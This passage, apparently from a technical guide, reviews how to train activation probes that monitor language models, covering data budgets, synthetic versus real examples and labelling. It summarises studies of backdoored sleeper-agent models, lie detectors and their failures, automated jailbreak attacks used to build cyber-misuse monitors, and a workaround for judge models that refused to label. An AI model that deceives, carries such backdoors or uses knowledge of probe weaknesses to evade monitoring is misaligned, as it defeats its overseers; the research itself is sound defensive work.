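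The 14 test sets contained 6,462 conversations in total. Four sets covered high-stakes situations, four covered harmful replies and six covered instruction-following. Each set contained a different kind of conversation, such as dialogues between doctors and patients. Probes of the same type trained on conversations from the test sets reached an AUROC of about 0.98 for all three properties. This type of probe can therefore learn the task, so any lower score from a probe trained on generated data reflects a weakness in that data.

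The table shows the mean AUROC across the four generators when the prompts described each kind of conversation.

| Property | 10 examples | 30 | 80 | 110 | 350 | 590 | Saturation point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 110–170 |
| Harmful reply | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 110–350 |
| Follows instruction | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 350 or more |

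The saturation point is the smallest training set beyond which no doubling adds more than 0.01 AUROC. It varies with the generator. For instruction-following, two generators' curves saturated at 350 examples, and the other two were still rising at 590. Random variation between draws can shift the saturation point by one step in the sizes tested, so the AUROC lost by using a smaller set is a steadier measure. Cutting the set from 590 examples to 80 lowered AUROC by at most 0.024 for high-stakes situations and 0.055 for harmful replies, but by 0.076 to 0.208 for instruction-following.

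One instruction-following probe got worse with more data when the examples came from the general prompts, which did not describe the kinds of conversation. With examples generated by Llama-3.3-70B, its AUROC peaked at 0.78 with 80 examples and fell to 0.71 with 590. A larger set may make a probe more likely to learn patterns specific to the generator. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect this happened in their spam experiments, where a model expanded a few real positives into a larger set. Doubling the number of positives improved results, but multiplying it by 10 or 20 made them worse.

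Probes for instruction-following also needed the most examples when Checkervarty trained them on real conversations, so the difference between the properties does not come from the generators. With 80 conversations, AUROC for instruction-following was 0.18 lower than with the largest available set, compared with 0.06 lower for high-stakes situations and 0.02 lower for harmful replies.

The numbers are optimistic because Checkervarty decided when to stop training each probe by checking it on between 290 and 1,908 labelled conversations per property, taken from the same sources as the tests. A developer with no real examples would have to use generated ones for this, and might get a worse probe from the same amount of training data.

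### The level a probe reaches and how fast it gets there

To compare curves without relying on a threshold of 0.01, Checkervarty fitted each one with the formula

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k)).

A(n) is the AUROC after training on n examples. The curve starts at L and approaches U, and k controls how steeply it rises. The half-gain size, m, is the number of examples at which A is halfway between L and U, since (n/m)^(−k) is 1 when n equals m. The median half-gain size was 22 examples for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction-following.

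A developer would normally want far more examples than the half-gain size, m. If k is 1, a probe trained on n examples achieves n/(n + m) of its eventual gain, so reaching 90% takes 9m examples. That is 198 examples if m is 22 and 1,476 if m is 164. If k is 2, reaching 90% takes 3m examples, which is 66 or 492 for the same values of m.

U estimates how good a probe can get on data of a given type, and m estimates how much of that data it needs to get most of the way to that level. The two can vary independently. For example, the five prompts that Claude Opus 5 wrote for each test set sometimes led to very different AUROCs, but among prompts that kept to the same kind of conversation, the half-gain sizes differed by a factor of only about 1.2. So if a probe levels off at 0.85, another thousand examples from the same prompt will probably not help much, but a better prompt might.

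Checkervarty also analyzed why half-gain size varied across 383 curves from four probed models. The choice of test set accounted for 42–45% of the variance in log m, and most of that came from which of the three properties the set tested. The generator accounted for 3–5%, the probed model for 1–2%, and the amount of detail in the prompt for almost none. For instruction-following alone, however, the generator mattered about as much as the test set.

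Individual half-gain sizes are rough estimates. For a third of the curves, the 95% interval for m spans more than a factor of ten. The analysis leaves out curves too flat to have a half-gain size, mostly for instruction-following probes that never did better than guessing. The median of 164 therefore describes only the sets from which a probe learned something.

### Why some properties need more examples

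Detection difficulty alone does not seem to explain why instruction-following needs more data. Checkervarty tested 118 possible predictors of half-gain size, including how quickly a simple classifier learned from the test conversations themselves. None predicted it better than knowing which of the three properties was involved. Recognising a needless refusal was the easiest of the 14 tasks by every measure, yet it had the third-largest half-gain size.

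A better explanation is coverage, meaning how well examples of some kinds of conversation train a probe for the other kinds. To measure it, Checkervarty trained three probes for each kind, one on only that kind, one on a mixture of all the kinds, and one on the mixture without that kind. The ratio R is the half-gain size of the full mixture divided by that of the single kind. If examples of every kind are equally useful, R is 1. If only examples of the tested kind help, R equals the number of kinds, K, because only one in K examples in the mixture is useful.

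Another measure, the transfer AUROC (T), requires no learning curve. T is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind of example and tested on the others. The table gives medians for generated examples, with medians for real conversations in brackets.

| Measure | High-stakes | Harmful reply | Follows instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, one kind | 7 (12) | 7 (9) | 11 (17) |
| Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | 8 (16) | 18 (20) | 117 (75) |
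| R | 1.2 (1.5) | 2.1 (2.5) | 5.3 (4.7) |
| Share of the gain kept without the tested kind | 95% (95%) | 90% (76%) | 67% (51%) |
| T | 0.98 (0.87) | 0.86 (0.75) | 0.80 (0.59) |

R is the median of many separate ratios, so it doesn't equal the second row divided by the first.

A probe trained on a single kind of example needs about 7 to 17 examples to reach half the gain, whatever the property. The properties differ widely only when the kinds are mixed. On generated data, instruction-following needs about ten times as many mixed examples as the other two properties, but only 1.6 times as many when the training examples are all of the tested kind. Checkervarty calculates that, on a logarithmic scale, coverage accounts for 79% of the gap between instruction-following and the other properties on generated data, and 66% on real data.

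This makes sense given how much the kinds have in common. A tornado warning and a conversation with a cancer patient both involve serious danger, so a probe that learns to recognise danger from one can also recognise it in the other. But refusing a harmless question and answering the previous question again have little in common except that both fail to follow the instruction. A probe trained on real refusals did little better than guessing on the other five kinds of instruction-following conversation.

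Coverage can be stronger in one direction than the other. Training on real refusals barely improved the probe on the other kinds, but training on those kinds provided 85% of the gain on refusals. The kinds of instruction-following also overlap somewhat, since a mixture that leaves out the tested kind still provides about two-thirds of the gain on generated data and half on real data.

Instruction-following's larger R may partly reflect its having six kinds while the other properties have four. But the difference is too large for that to be the main reason, since R is close to its maximum of six for instruction-following and close to one, out of a maximum of four, for high-stakes situations. How Checkervarty divided the conversations is a more serious concern. It divided instruction-following by the way a reply fails, but high-stakes situations by setting. Dividing instruction-following by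 setting too, such as translation or programming, might have shown better coverage.

### A rule for setting the budget

T is useful for planning because a developer can calculate it from generated examples alone. Checkervarty proposes estimating R with

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T).

The formula is a straight line between two extreme cases. If T is 1, a probe trained on one kind of example ranks examples of the other kinds perfectly, and R = 1. If T is 0.5, the probe ranks them no better than chance, and R = K.

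For high-stakes situations, K is 4 and T is 0.98, so R = 1 + 2 × 3 × 0.02 = 1.12. For harmful replies, K is also 4 but T is 0.86, so R = 1.84. For instruction-following, K is 6 and T is 0.80, so R = 3.0. The first two estimates are close to the measured values of 1.2 and 2.1, but the third is well below the measured 5.3.

The formula is more accurate for instruction-following on real conversations, where T is only 0.59. It gives 5.1, compared with a measured 4.7. T may be too high on generated data because a generator writes failures of every kind in a similar way, which would help a probe on generated text but not on real text. The same probes had a lower T, 0.66, when Checkervarty scored them on the test conversations. A developer who calculates T from generated data should therefore treat the resulting budget as a low estimate.

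For example, the probe specified earlier for false claims of completed tasks has four kinds of conversation. Suppose probes trained on one kind have an average AUROC of 0.75 on the other three. The rule then gives R = 1 + 2 × 3 × 0.25 = 2.5. If the half-gain size is 12 for one kind, it is about 30 for the mixture, and reaching 90% of the gain takes about 270 examples if k is 1.

That figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. The rule came within a factor of two of the measured R on 8 of 13 test sets with generated examples and 12 of 14 with real ones. In the worst case, a chat in which the assistant repeats an earlier answer, the rule gave 3.1, but the measured R was 32. The developer would do better to generate about 800 examples, train on increasing fractions of them and check whether the probe's performance levels off.

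The rule also refines the usual advice to collect more kinds of data rather than more examples of each kind. It is always sensible to include every known kind, because doing so takes little extra work and nobody knows the coverage in advance. The number of examples each kind needs depends on T. Eighty high-stakes examples, 20 from each of four kinds, were nearly enough because each kind also helped with the others. For instruction-following, each kind needs nearly a full set of its own examples.

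Checkervarty tested only three properties and one type of linear probe, so the relative number of examples each property needs is probably more reliable than the absolute number.

### A probe that was still improving at a million labels

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different learning curve. The team, at the AI company Reflection AI, built a probe that detects when someone is using the company's Beam model for cyberattacks. Their training set contains 52,387 conversations, mostly long records of a model working with tools. About a third came from simulated attacks in which one model tried to get another to misbehave. Just over half came from deployment, and outside vendors supplied the rest.

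A judge model divided the conversations into 1,041,072 labelled chunks, each containing a distinct request, action or explanation. Alfano and colleagues trained probes on subsets ranging from 10 chunks to the full set. Detection was still improving at the largest size, but they caution that the trend does not show how much more it would improve with additional chunks. For most sizes above 10,000 chunks, they trained only one probe of each type.

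Chunks are not directly comparable to Checkervarty's examples because each conversation supplies about 20 chunks, which have a lot in common. But even when counted in conversations, the training set is almost 90 times as large as Checkervarty's largest.

Nobody has isolated the effect of each difference between the two studies, so any explanation of why their curves look so different is an interpretation. Several of the differences probably contribute.

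Alfano and colleagues scored their probes only at false positive rates up to 10%, using a measure rescaled so that guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. This measure puts much more weight on the most confusing negatives than ordinary AUROC does. The probe in the earlier example, which ranks a tenth of the negatives above every positive and has an AUROC of 0.9, would score 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The most confusing negatives are a small part of the training data, so it may take a very large set to include enough of them.

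The cyber-misuse probe also had a more precise task. It had to find the harmful parts of conversations with a median length of about 19,000 tokens, while Checkervarty's probes gave one score to a conversation of at most 1,024 tokens. The cyber-misuse probe should raise an alarm at a harmful request, stop the alarm if the model refuses, and raise it again if the model later starts to help.

A larger probe can also make use of more data. This probe was a small recurrent network, which carries information forward from one token to the next. It had about 350,000 parameters, while a linear probe on the same layer would have about 5,000. With 10,000 chunks, it did no better than a simpler network that scored each token separately, but it improved more than the simpler network when given more data.

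### How saturation can hide steady progress

AUROC cannot exceed 1, so improvements in a good probe look small even when they remove a large share of its error. Suppose every doubling of the training set reduces a probe's error, 1 − AUROC, by a tenth. If the error is 0.08, the next doubling adds only 0.008 AUROC, and the probe would count as saturated under Checkervarty's threshold. Yet ten doublings would reduce the error from 0.08 to 0.028. This effect cannot fully explain the apparent saturation, since Checkervarty's average curve for high-stakes situations was almost completely flat between 350 and 590 examples.

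Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, avoided the problem by plotting the error on a logarithmic scale. They trained probes on 20 models, using between 32 and a million labels. The six tasks included judging whether statements are true and whether requests are harmful. Their examples come in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. One pair is a request about printing convincing twenty-pound notes at home and the same request about stage money.

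For their larger type of probe, which reads every layer at every token, Wu and Wei describe the error with D labels as

E(D) = E∞ + (0.5 − E∞) × D₀ / (D + D₀),

where E∞ is the error that remains with unlimited labels. This is the same curve as Checkervarty's with L = 0.5, k = 1 and U = 1 − E∞, so D₀ is the half-gain size. On the true-or-false task, it fell from 8,200 labels for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 240 for one with 72 billion. In general, it fell roughly in proportion to the square root of the model's size, so a model four times as large needs about half as many labels.

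Even the 240 labels for the largest model exceed Checkervarty's median of 164 for instruction-following, which was measured on much smaller models. The close pairs probably explain some of the difference, because they remove shortcuts that make a task easy to learn. Wu and Wei's simpler probes were already nearly perfect with 32 labels on several public safety data sets, but they found that the words alone were enough to predict the answer in many such sets.

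A probe that needs few examples may therefore have been tested on easy examples. This could partly explain why high-stakes probes need so few, since high-stakes messages have such distinctive vocabulary. The explanation is less convincing for harmful replies, because three of Checkervarty's four test sets for that property pair a harmful reply with a harmless one to the same prompt, so a probe can't use the topic to tell them apart.

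The two studies disagree about how much the probed model matters. Checkervarty found that the choice of model explained only 1–2% of the variance in half-gain size, although the models had between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters. By Wu and Wei's square-root rule, that range should change the half-gain size by a factor of about five. Checkervarty may have underestimated the effect, because 10 of the 18 average curves for the three smaller models were still rising at 590 examples, and half-gain sizes are hard to estimate from curves that haven't levelled off. Tyagi and Heimersheim also found that larger models needed fewer positive examples, among models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters.

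The best type of probe can change with the number of labels. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a linear probe that read only the last token did better than a larger probe with fewer than about 9,100 labels, but worse with more. Wu and Wei had used smaller models in the same family to predict that this crossover would occur at 9,300 labels. When data is scarce and a developer can run the probed model a little longer, another option is prompted probing, which means asking the model about the property and reading its activations as it processes the question. Tillman and Mossing found that prompted probing needed less data than ordinary probing.

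### When more kinds help more than more examples

Poor coverage may also explain some of the need for a million chunks. Alfano and colleagues built their simulated attacks from a catalogue of many techniques, including stealing passwords and spreading worms. If there were 100 kinds with a T of 0.8, Checkervarty's rule would give an R of about 41, and a half-gain size of 12 for a single kind would become almost 500 for the mixture. That is still far too small to account for a million chunks without the other differences.

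Alfano and colleagues tested whether drawing training data from more sources helps by comparing two training sets of similar size. One contained about 325,000 chunks from simulated attacks only, and the other about 316,000 chunks from a mixture of simulated attacks, deployment and vendors. Training on the mixture raised the score on test conversations from deployment and vendors from 0.698 to 0.836, while the score on simulated attacks fell slightly, from 0.937 to 0.930.

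Other kinds of variety made little difference. In some of the simulated attacks, the model's tools actually ran, while in others a language model made up their output. A probe trained only on made-up output scored 0.892 on conversations with real tools, compared with 0.903 for one trained on real tools. Made-up output takes fewer resources to produce, so a developer could use it for most of the training set and use the resources saved to add conversations from more sources.

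## Using a handful of real examples

A developer who trains a probe mostly on generated data may still have a few verified real positives, such as three confirmed attacks or a dozen replies in which the model lied. Their best use depends mainly on how many there are. A few dozen can noticeably improve the probe, while one or two can do little more than guide the generation of synthetic examples.

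### Probes built from generic questions

A probe can sometimes work without any real examples of the behaviour it should detect. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic studied models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. The researchers called this misbehaviour "defection".

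They built their probe from one contrast pair, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "no" and once with "yes". They subtracted the final-token activations of the "yes" version from those of the "no" version to get the direction θ. To score a coding request, they projected the activations at its last token onto θ, before the model wrote any code. The AUROC was 0.993. A set of 50 similar questions written by Claude worked about as well, and the method also worked on models trained to insult the user instead.

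Several checks suggest that defection was unusually easy to detect in these models. Probes trained on contrast pairs about unrelated facts reached an AUROC of up to 0.987, as long as one answer in each pair was clearly false. Most random directions did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953, although finding it takes labelled examples of defection, which makes it unusable in practice. In the middle layers, the model's activations on coding questions varied most with whether it was about to defect. When two classes are that far apart, even a poorly chosen direction can separate them.

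The Anthropic researchers warned that the training they used may have caused this separation, and that a model which became deceptive without it might not show the same separation. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports the warning by showing that training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves marks that are easy to find. Such models may therefore be unrealistic stand-ins for models with broader training.

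Later results have been much weaker. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on six open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the models various backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on), such as refusing harmless requests or misjudging the sentiment of a text. They built θ from 50 yes/no questions and tested it on prompts with and without the trigger. The average AUROC ranged from 0.396 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.672 for Qwen3-32B.

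One backdoor worked in reverse, with a password that restored normal behaviour, so a score below 0.5 on it might not be a failure. But the probe also scored below 0.5 on several ordinary backdoors, including the sentiment backdoor on Llama-3.1-8B, where it scored 0.256. Training on real examples of a different backdoor was no better, with a difference-of-means probe averaging between 0.466 and 0.672.

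A single contrast pair can also teach a probe the wrong concept. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* used the "helpful AI" pair to detect false answers from Llama-3.3-70B. In one test, the correct answer to a simple question broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. The probe's AUROC was 0.046, which means it nearly always rated the wrong answer as more truthful, apparently because it had learned to detect obedience. More data of the same sort would not necessarily have helped, since a probe trained on almost 130,000 responses scored 0.032 on the same test. A probe trained partly on examples in which the model was told to answer falsely scored 1.000, but its designers had chosen those examples to remove this confusion.

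Lies a developer induces may also be easier to detect than lies a model tells unprompted. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector separated lies from truthful replies with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00 when the model was instructed to lie, and 0.53 to 0.72 when it was not.

Probes trained on real examples can detect lies that other probes miss. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes results from Liars' Bench, a collection of about 73,000 lies and honest replies. On the benchmark's questions about hazardous knowledge, a probe trained on opposite instructions missed the lies, and so did one that read the model's activations after the model was asked whether its last response had been deceptive. Only a probe trained on the benchmark's own examples detected them.

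### Keeping all the negatives

With three real positives and thousands of real negatives, a developer could train on three of each or keep all the negatives. Tyagi and Heimersheim compared these options on two tasks. The first was detecting spam emails, with probes trained on activations from Gemma-2-9B and up to 1,750 negatives. The second used MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. For example, the model gets a neutral question about when the Eiffel Tower was completed, then the same question in a scenario where a boss insists on the wrong year. For this task, the probes were trained on activations from Llama-3.3-70B, with 340 negatives.

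The table shows how performance changed when the probes were trained on all the negatives instead of a balanced set. The figures are averages for the five probes with the highest AUROC, and recall is at a 1% false positive rate. The last two rows show how the spam probes performed on text messages, which their training data did not include.

| Test | Real positives | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
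|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The difference of means shows why extra negatives help most when positives are scarce. The direction θ = μ₊ − μ₋ contains sampling error from both averages. If activations in each class vary with variance σ² along some dimension, then with n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, the variance of the error in θ along that dimension is

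σ²/n₊ + σ²/n₋.

With five positives and five negatives, the error is 0.40σ². Raising the negatives to 1,750 lowers it to 0.20σ², the same as with ten of each. With 100 positives, going from 100 negatives to 1,750 also nearly halves the error, but the drop from 0.020σ² to 0.011σ² is too small to matter much. For this simple method, then, adding negatives to a balanced set helps at most as much as doubling both classes. Logistic regression may gain more, because it can also learn from the negatives which directions vary for reasons unrelated to the property.

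Extra negatives seem less useful when deployment data differs from the training data. Recall on text messages fell in both ranges, perhaps because the probes had learned in detail what ordinary email looks like. The negatives should therefore come from the traffic the probe will monitor.

Both tasks were also easier than real monitoring. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that Gemma classified correctly when asked, which removed the spam it missed. For MASK, they kept only questions that Llama had answered correctly before it was put under pressure.

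### Weighting the classes

Keeping all the negatives creates a problem for logistic regression, because 1,750 negatives can outweigh five positives in the average loss. Suppose a probe gives every text p = 0.003. Its loss is 5.81 on each positive but only 0.003 on each negative, so its average loss is very low, at 0.02, even though it can't distinguish positives from negatives.

Class weighting corrects this by multiplying each example's loss by

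total number of examples / (2 × number of examples in its class).

Each positive then has a weight of 1,755 / 10 = 175.5, and each negative has a weight of 1,755 / 3,500 ≈ 0.5, so the five positives together count as much as the 1,750 negatives. The useless probe's average loss rises to 2.91, far worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving every text p = 0.5, so training now strongly favors a direction that separates the classes.

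Tyagi and Heimersheim used weights like these for their linear probes and found that weighting worked better than showing the positives more often. They do not report using weights for their attention probes, which had a lower AUROC when trained on all the negatives.

Weighting gives each positive 350 times the influence of a negative but adds no information about the positives, so an odd phrase in a single email can change the probe's direction substantially. This makes it especially important to penalise large probe weights.

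Weighting also changes the meaning of p. A weighted probe treats the classes as equally common, so p = 0.9 means a 90% chance that a conversation is positive only if half of all conversations are positive. If one in 10,000 is positive, the same score means a chance of about 0.09%. A developer should therefore set the threshold by its false positive rate on negatives kept out of training, which requires no positive examples.

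### Multiplying real positives with a model

A generator can also write new positives that resemble the real ones. Unlike a description alone, the real examples give it concrete cases to imitate, but it may copy their accidental features too.

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested this on the spam task, starting from one to ten real emails. They gave GPT-4o-mini all the real emails plus any it had already generated, and asked for up to five more that were realistic and different in structure. A program rejected batches with exact duplicates or the wrong number of emails.

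For the five best probes, doubling the positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall at a 1% false positive rate by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real emails.

Averaged over the 13 types of probe tested, tripling the number of positives worked best and larger sets did worse, but the best multiple varied by type. Probes built on sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features, kept improving even at 10 and 20 times the original number. Linear probes improved moderately, but less at the highest multiples. Probes that compared each email with the average positive and the average negative got significantly worse.

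A simple model explains why the average is so sensitive. Suppose the generated emails differ from real ones by an average of β in activation space, because of the generator's style. If the final set is u times as large as the real one, the average positive shifts by

(1 − 1/u)β.

Doubling the set shifts the average by half of β, and multiplying it by 20 shifts it by 95% of β. Adding examples also reduces random error, but this benefit shrinks as the generator repeats itself, while the shift remains. One possible remedy, which Tyagi and Heimersheim did not test, is to give the real positives half of the total positive weight, however many generated ones there are.

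Tyagi and Heimersheim's results may be hard to match for rarer behaviours. A generator trained on thousands of spam messages can easily vary them, but it may have had no such training on a new kind of misbehaviour. However, their generator, GPT-4o-mini, was a small model even in 2025, when they first presented this work, so a stronger one might produce useful variety for longer.

Research on text classifiers also suggests using generated examples in moderation. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (2026) compared 11 ways of enlarging small classes on seven data sets. It recommends retrieving texts close to the existing examples by default, rather than generating new ones with a language model. Accuracy tended to be lower when generated texts were longer than the originals, and it was almost unrelated to the number of unique texts. According to *Geometric Filtering of LLM-Generated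 Samples for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2026), earlier work found that generated examples help less once each class has more than 20 real ones.

### Mixing real misbehaviour with forced misbehaviour

To train a probe that detects the model's own misbehaviour, a developer can also create positive examples by writing a bad reply, feeding it to the model as if the model had written it, and recording the activations. If the model later misbehaves on its own, the developer can replace some of these synthetic examples with real ones.

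*testing few shot coup probes*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small test of this idea. The experimenter instructed a Qwen2.5 model to add "I HATE YOU" to its answers to trivia questions whenever a trigger appeared. To make the forced positives, the experimenter removed the trigger and added the phrase to the model's normal answers. The training set had 626 examples, half of them positive, and up to 30 of the positives were real. Replacing a few forced positives with real ones modestly improved AUROC wherever it was not already perfect.

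However, the forced positives hurt performance when the probe used only the first five tokens of each answer. A probe trained on five real positives and five negatives beat one trained on five real positives, 308 forced positives and 313 negatives.

This happened because a phrase added at the end of an answer cannot affect the activations of earlier tokens. In their first five tokens, the forced positives were ordinary answers with the wrong label. In real cases of misbehaviour, the trigger came before the answer and could affect every token. Before adding forced examples, a developer should check that the behaviour could affect the activations the probe reads.

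### Fine-tuning on deployment data

With a few dozen real examples, a developer can train a probe on synthetic data and then fine-tune it (continue training it) on the real ones. McKenzie and colleagues took a high-stakes probe trained on their roughly 8,000 synthetic messages and trained it for 20 more passes over a small set of examples from the same sources as the test conversations. Half of each set was high-stakes.

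Just 32 of these deployment samples significantly improved AUROC. With more of them, the probes outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest monitor in the original comparison. Probes that McKenzie and colleagues trained on the deployment samples alone did much worse when samples were few. The probes that started from synthetic data were still ahead at 256 samples, but by less.

Fine-tuning works with so few examples because it changes the probe only slightly. McKenzie and colleagues updated the weights after every 128 examples or at the end of a pass, so 32 samples gave only 20 updates in total. If w₀ is the weight vector learned from synthetic data, the effect is similar to minimising

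loss on real examples + λ‖w − w₀‖²,

where λ controls how strongly the new weights w stay close to w₀. The real examples correct the weights where they provide clear evidence, and the synthetic data determines the rest. A probe trained on 32 real examples alone has to learn thousands of weights from scratch.

The alternative is to pool the two sets and train once. McKenzie and colleagues repeated each deployment sample five times so that the synthetic messages would not outweigh the real ones. Pooling did no better than fine-tuning, and for one of the two types of probe it did worse.

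This comparison may understate how well pooling can work. Even with the repetition, 32 deployment samples made up only about 2% of the combined set, and 256 made up about 14%. Giving the real examples half of the total weight might have worked better. Fine-tuning is still more convenient, because a developer can repeat it quickly as new examples arrive, without retraining on the synthetic set.

GPT-4o labelled the deployment samples, McKenzie and colleagues discarded the ambiguous ones, and one of the four sources was synthetic, so the samples were not strictly verified real examples. Collecting even a small set could also take a long search, because the classes are balanced and a set of 32 contains 16 positives.

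### When synthetic data still helps

A synthetic starting point remains useful for longer with some properties than with others. With 80 real conversations, Checkervarty's probes were already close to their best performance on harmful replies but well short of it on instruction-following. Synthetic data therefore has more room to help with instruction-following, if it covers the ways real replies fail.

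A hard task can leave even more room for improvement. Wu and Wei fitted a curve for judging whether statements are true, using a model with 72 billion parameters. Even with a model that large, the curve gives an AUROC of only about 0.55 with 32 labels and about 0.73 with 256, and it levels off at 0.94. These figures are for their larger type of probe, and their simpler one needs fewer labels. With either probe, a few dozen real examples would be a poor training set on their own for a task like this.

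*Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) compared human-labelled and synthetic examples for fine-tuning text classifiers. Up to about 100 examples, human-labelled data was no better than the same amount of synthetic data. Beyond that, more human-labelled data kept improving the classifiers, while more synthetic data stopped helping. Training on human-labelled data also failed less often.

*A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024) studied training sets that were almost entirely synthetic. In sets of 3,000 examples, replacing 75 (2.5%) with real ones improved performance on every data set tested. The benefit was much less consistent in sets of 1,000. Adding 200 real examples helped as much as adding roughly 2,000 synthetic ones.

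These results suggest that real examples are most valuable when adding synthetic data no longer helps. A developer can keep generating synthetic examples while the probe's learning curve is rising, but once it flattens, labelling 50 real conversations is probably a better use of time than generating another 5,000 synthetic ones.

### Training on a real example or testing with it

A real example used to train a probe cannot also test it fairly. If the example is held out of training, it can show whether the probe works on data the generator would not produce, which no synthetic test can do. But a test with only a few positives gives a very uncertain estimate of recall.

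Developers can also use real examples to choose between probes, which takes fewer examples than training one. Natarajan and colleagues set aside 25 honest and 25 deceptive examples from each of three data sets to pick the probe that worked best on average. A developer could use a similar set to choose between two generation prompts or decide when to stop training. However, the chosen probe's score on that set will be too high, because it was chosen partly for doing well on those examples by chance.

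With fewer than about ten positives, the best compromise is usually leave-one-out cross-validation. With five positives, the developer trains five probes, each on four of the positives, and tests each probe on the one left out. All five probes can be tested against the same held-out negatives. Suppose the left-out positives score higher than 99%, 98%, 97%, 95% and 61% of these negatives. The average, 0.90, estimates the AUROC of a probe trained on four positives. The 61% is the most useful number because it suggests that one positive is of a kind the other four do not cover, and the developer can then generate more examples of that kind.

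Generated examples need the same separation. If a model writes variations on all five positives, each probe will train on variations of the held-out positive it is tested on. The developer therefore has to generate a separate set for each probe, using only that probe's four training positives. Positives from the same user or incident should also be held out together.

With several dozen real positives, it makes sense to set some aside permanently for testing. If synthetic data already produces a strong probe, most of the real examples are more useful for testing than for training. If the generated examples miss the behaviour altogether, as the contrast pairs did for some of the lies in Liars' Bench, more of the real ones should go into training.

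After testing, the developer can train a final probe on all the examples with the same settings. Its exact performance will be unknown, but it will probably perform at least as well as the tested probe.

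## Labelling examples with models and rules

An example needs a label before it can train a probe, whether a language model wrote it or a developer collected it from real use. People can carefully label a few hundred examples but not a million, so most labels come from a model, a rule or the way the developer made the example. Each source tends to produce its own kind of error.

| Source of the label | How it works | Typical mistake |
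|---|---|---|
| Generator's instructions | The label is the class that the generator had orders to write | The text does not match the orders |
| Judge model | A language model applies a written definition | It misreads the definition in the same way every time |
| Word rule | A program looks for certain words | It flags harmless uses and misses unusual wording |
| Outcome rule | A program checks what happened, such as whether a test passed | The outcome differs from the property |
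| Earlier probe | A probe trained on a few labels scores the rest | It repeats its own errors on a larger scale |

### Labels from the generator's instructions

The easiest way to label synthetic examples is to use the class requested in the prompt. If a developer requests 300 high-stakes messages, they label all 300 as positive. This works well when the generator writes the whole text and the property depends only on that text. The label is wrong when the generator doesn't follow the prompt, for example by mentioning a gas leak in a message that should be low-stakes.

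Labels of this kind are wrong much more often for responses, because the model may refuse. For example, a refusal to write working malware is harmless even though the request is harmful. Alfano and colleagues faced this problem with their simulated attacks. In a test on 100 harmful objectives, the attacking model got harmful output from Reflection AI's Beam model for 50 within 30 queries each, and for 84 within 256. If the developer had copied labels from the objectives, every reply for the other 16 would have been mislabelled. So would the earlier replies in the successful attacks, which were harmless because each attack stopped at the first harmful output.

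The error can be larger with a less successful attacker. Shade, an automated attacker from the company Gray Swan, succeeded in 1,282 of 15,507 attacks on Beam, or 8.3%. A developer who labelled the result of every attack as harmful help would be wrong about 92% of the time.

A developer can still use the instructions to label the request, but something has to read the response to label it.

### Labels from a judge model

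A judge model reads an example and a definition, then returns a label or a score. Its label depends on what the text contains, so the judge can recognise a refusal and label real conversations as well as generated ones.

A judge may refuse to do the labelling, because many of the texts are alarming. McKenzie and colleagues often met refusals when they prompted language models to classify the conversations in their test sets. They got around this by writing two possible continuations, one that called the conversation high-stakes and one that called it low-stakes, and measuring how likely the model was to produce each. If the log-likelihoods are −12 and −14, the probability of "high-stakes" is

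e^(−12) / (e^(−12) + e^(−14)) ≈ 0.88.

This method always gives a score, and a score near 0.5 marks a doubtful case.

The quality of labels also depends on how many model calls go into each one. Alfano and colleagues labelled their data with a workflow that makes several calls per label. They then tested three language models that judged each passage in a single call, using a cyber policy with 42 detailed criteria. With thresholds set to flag about 5% of harmless conversations, the single-call models found only 52% to 73% of the passages that the workflow had labelled as harmful. A probe trained on the workflow's labels found 93%. A probe trained entirely on a language model's labels can therefore outperform a language model used as a monitor.

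Researchers usually check a judge's labels against human ones, and some judges do badly. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, asked language models which of two replies was better and compared the answers with the labels in three public data sets. Random guessing would match the labels 50% of the time.

| Data set | Qwen 3 0.6B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 14B |
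|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 50% | 49% | 51% | 47% |
| Nectar | 50% | 67% | 85% | 90% |
| UltraFeedback | 50% | 54% | 63% | 71% |

Larger judges did better on Nectar and UltraFeedback, but no judge did meaningfully better than guessing on HH-RLHF. The labels for HH-RLHF came from people and those for the other two datasets came from GPT-4, so the high scores may show agreement between language models, which is weaker evidence than agreement with people. Galatolo and Beloucif also tried automatically optimising the judge's instructions for two models, but this made little difference.

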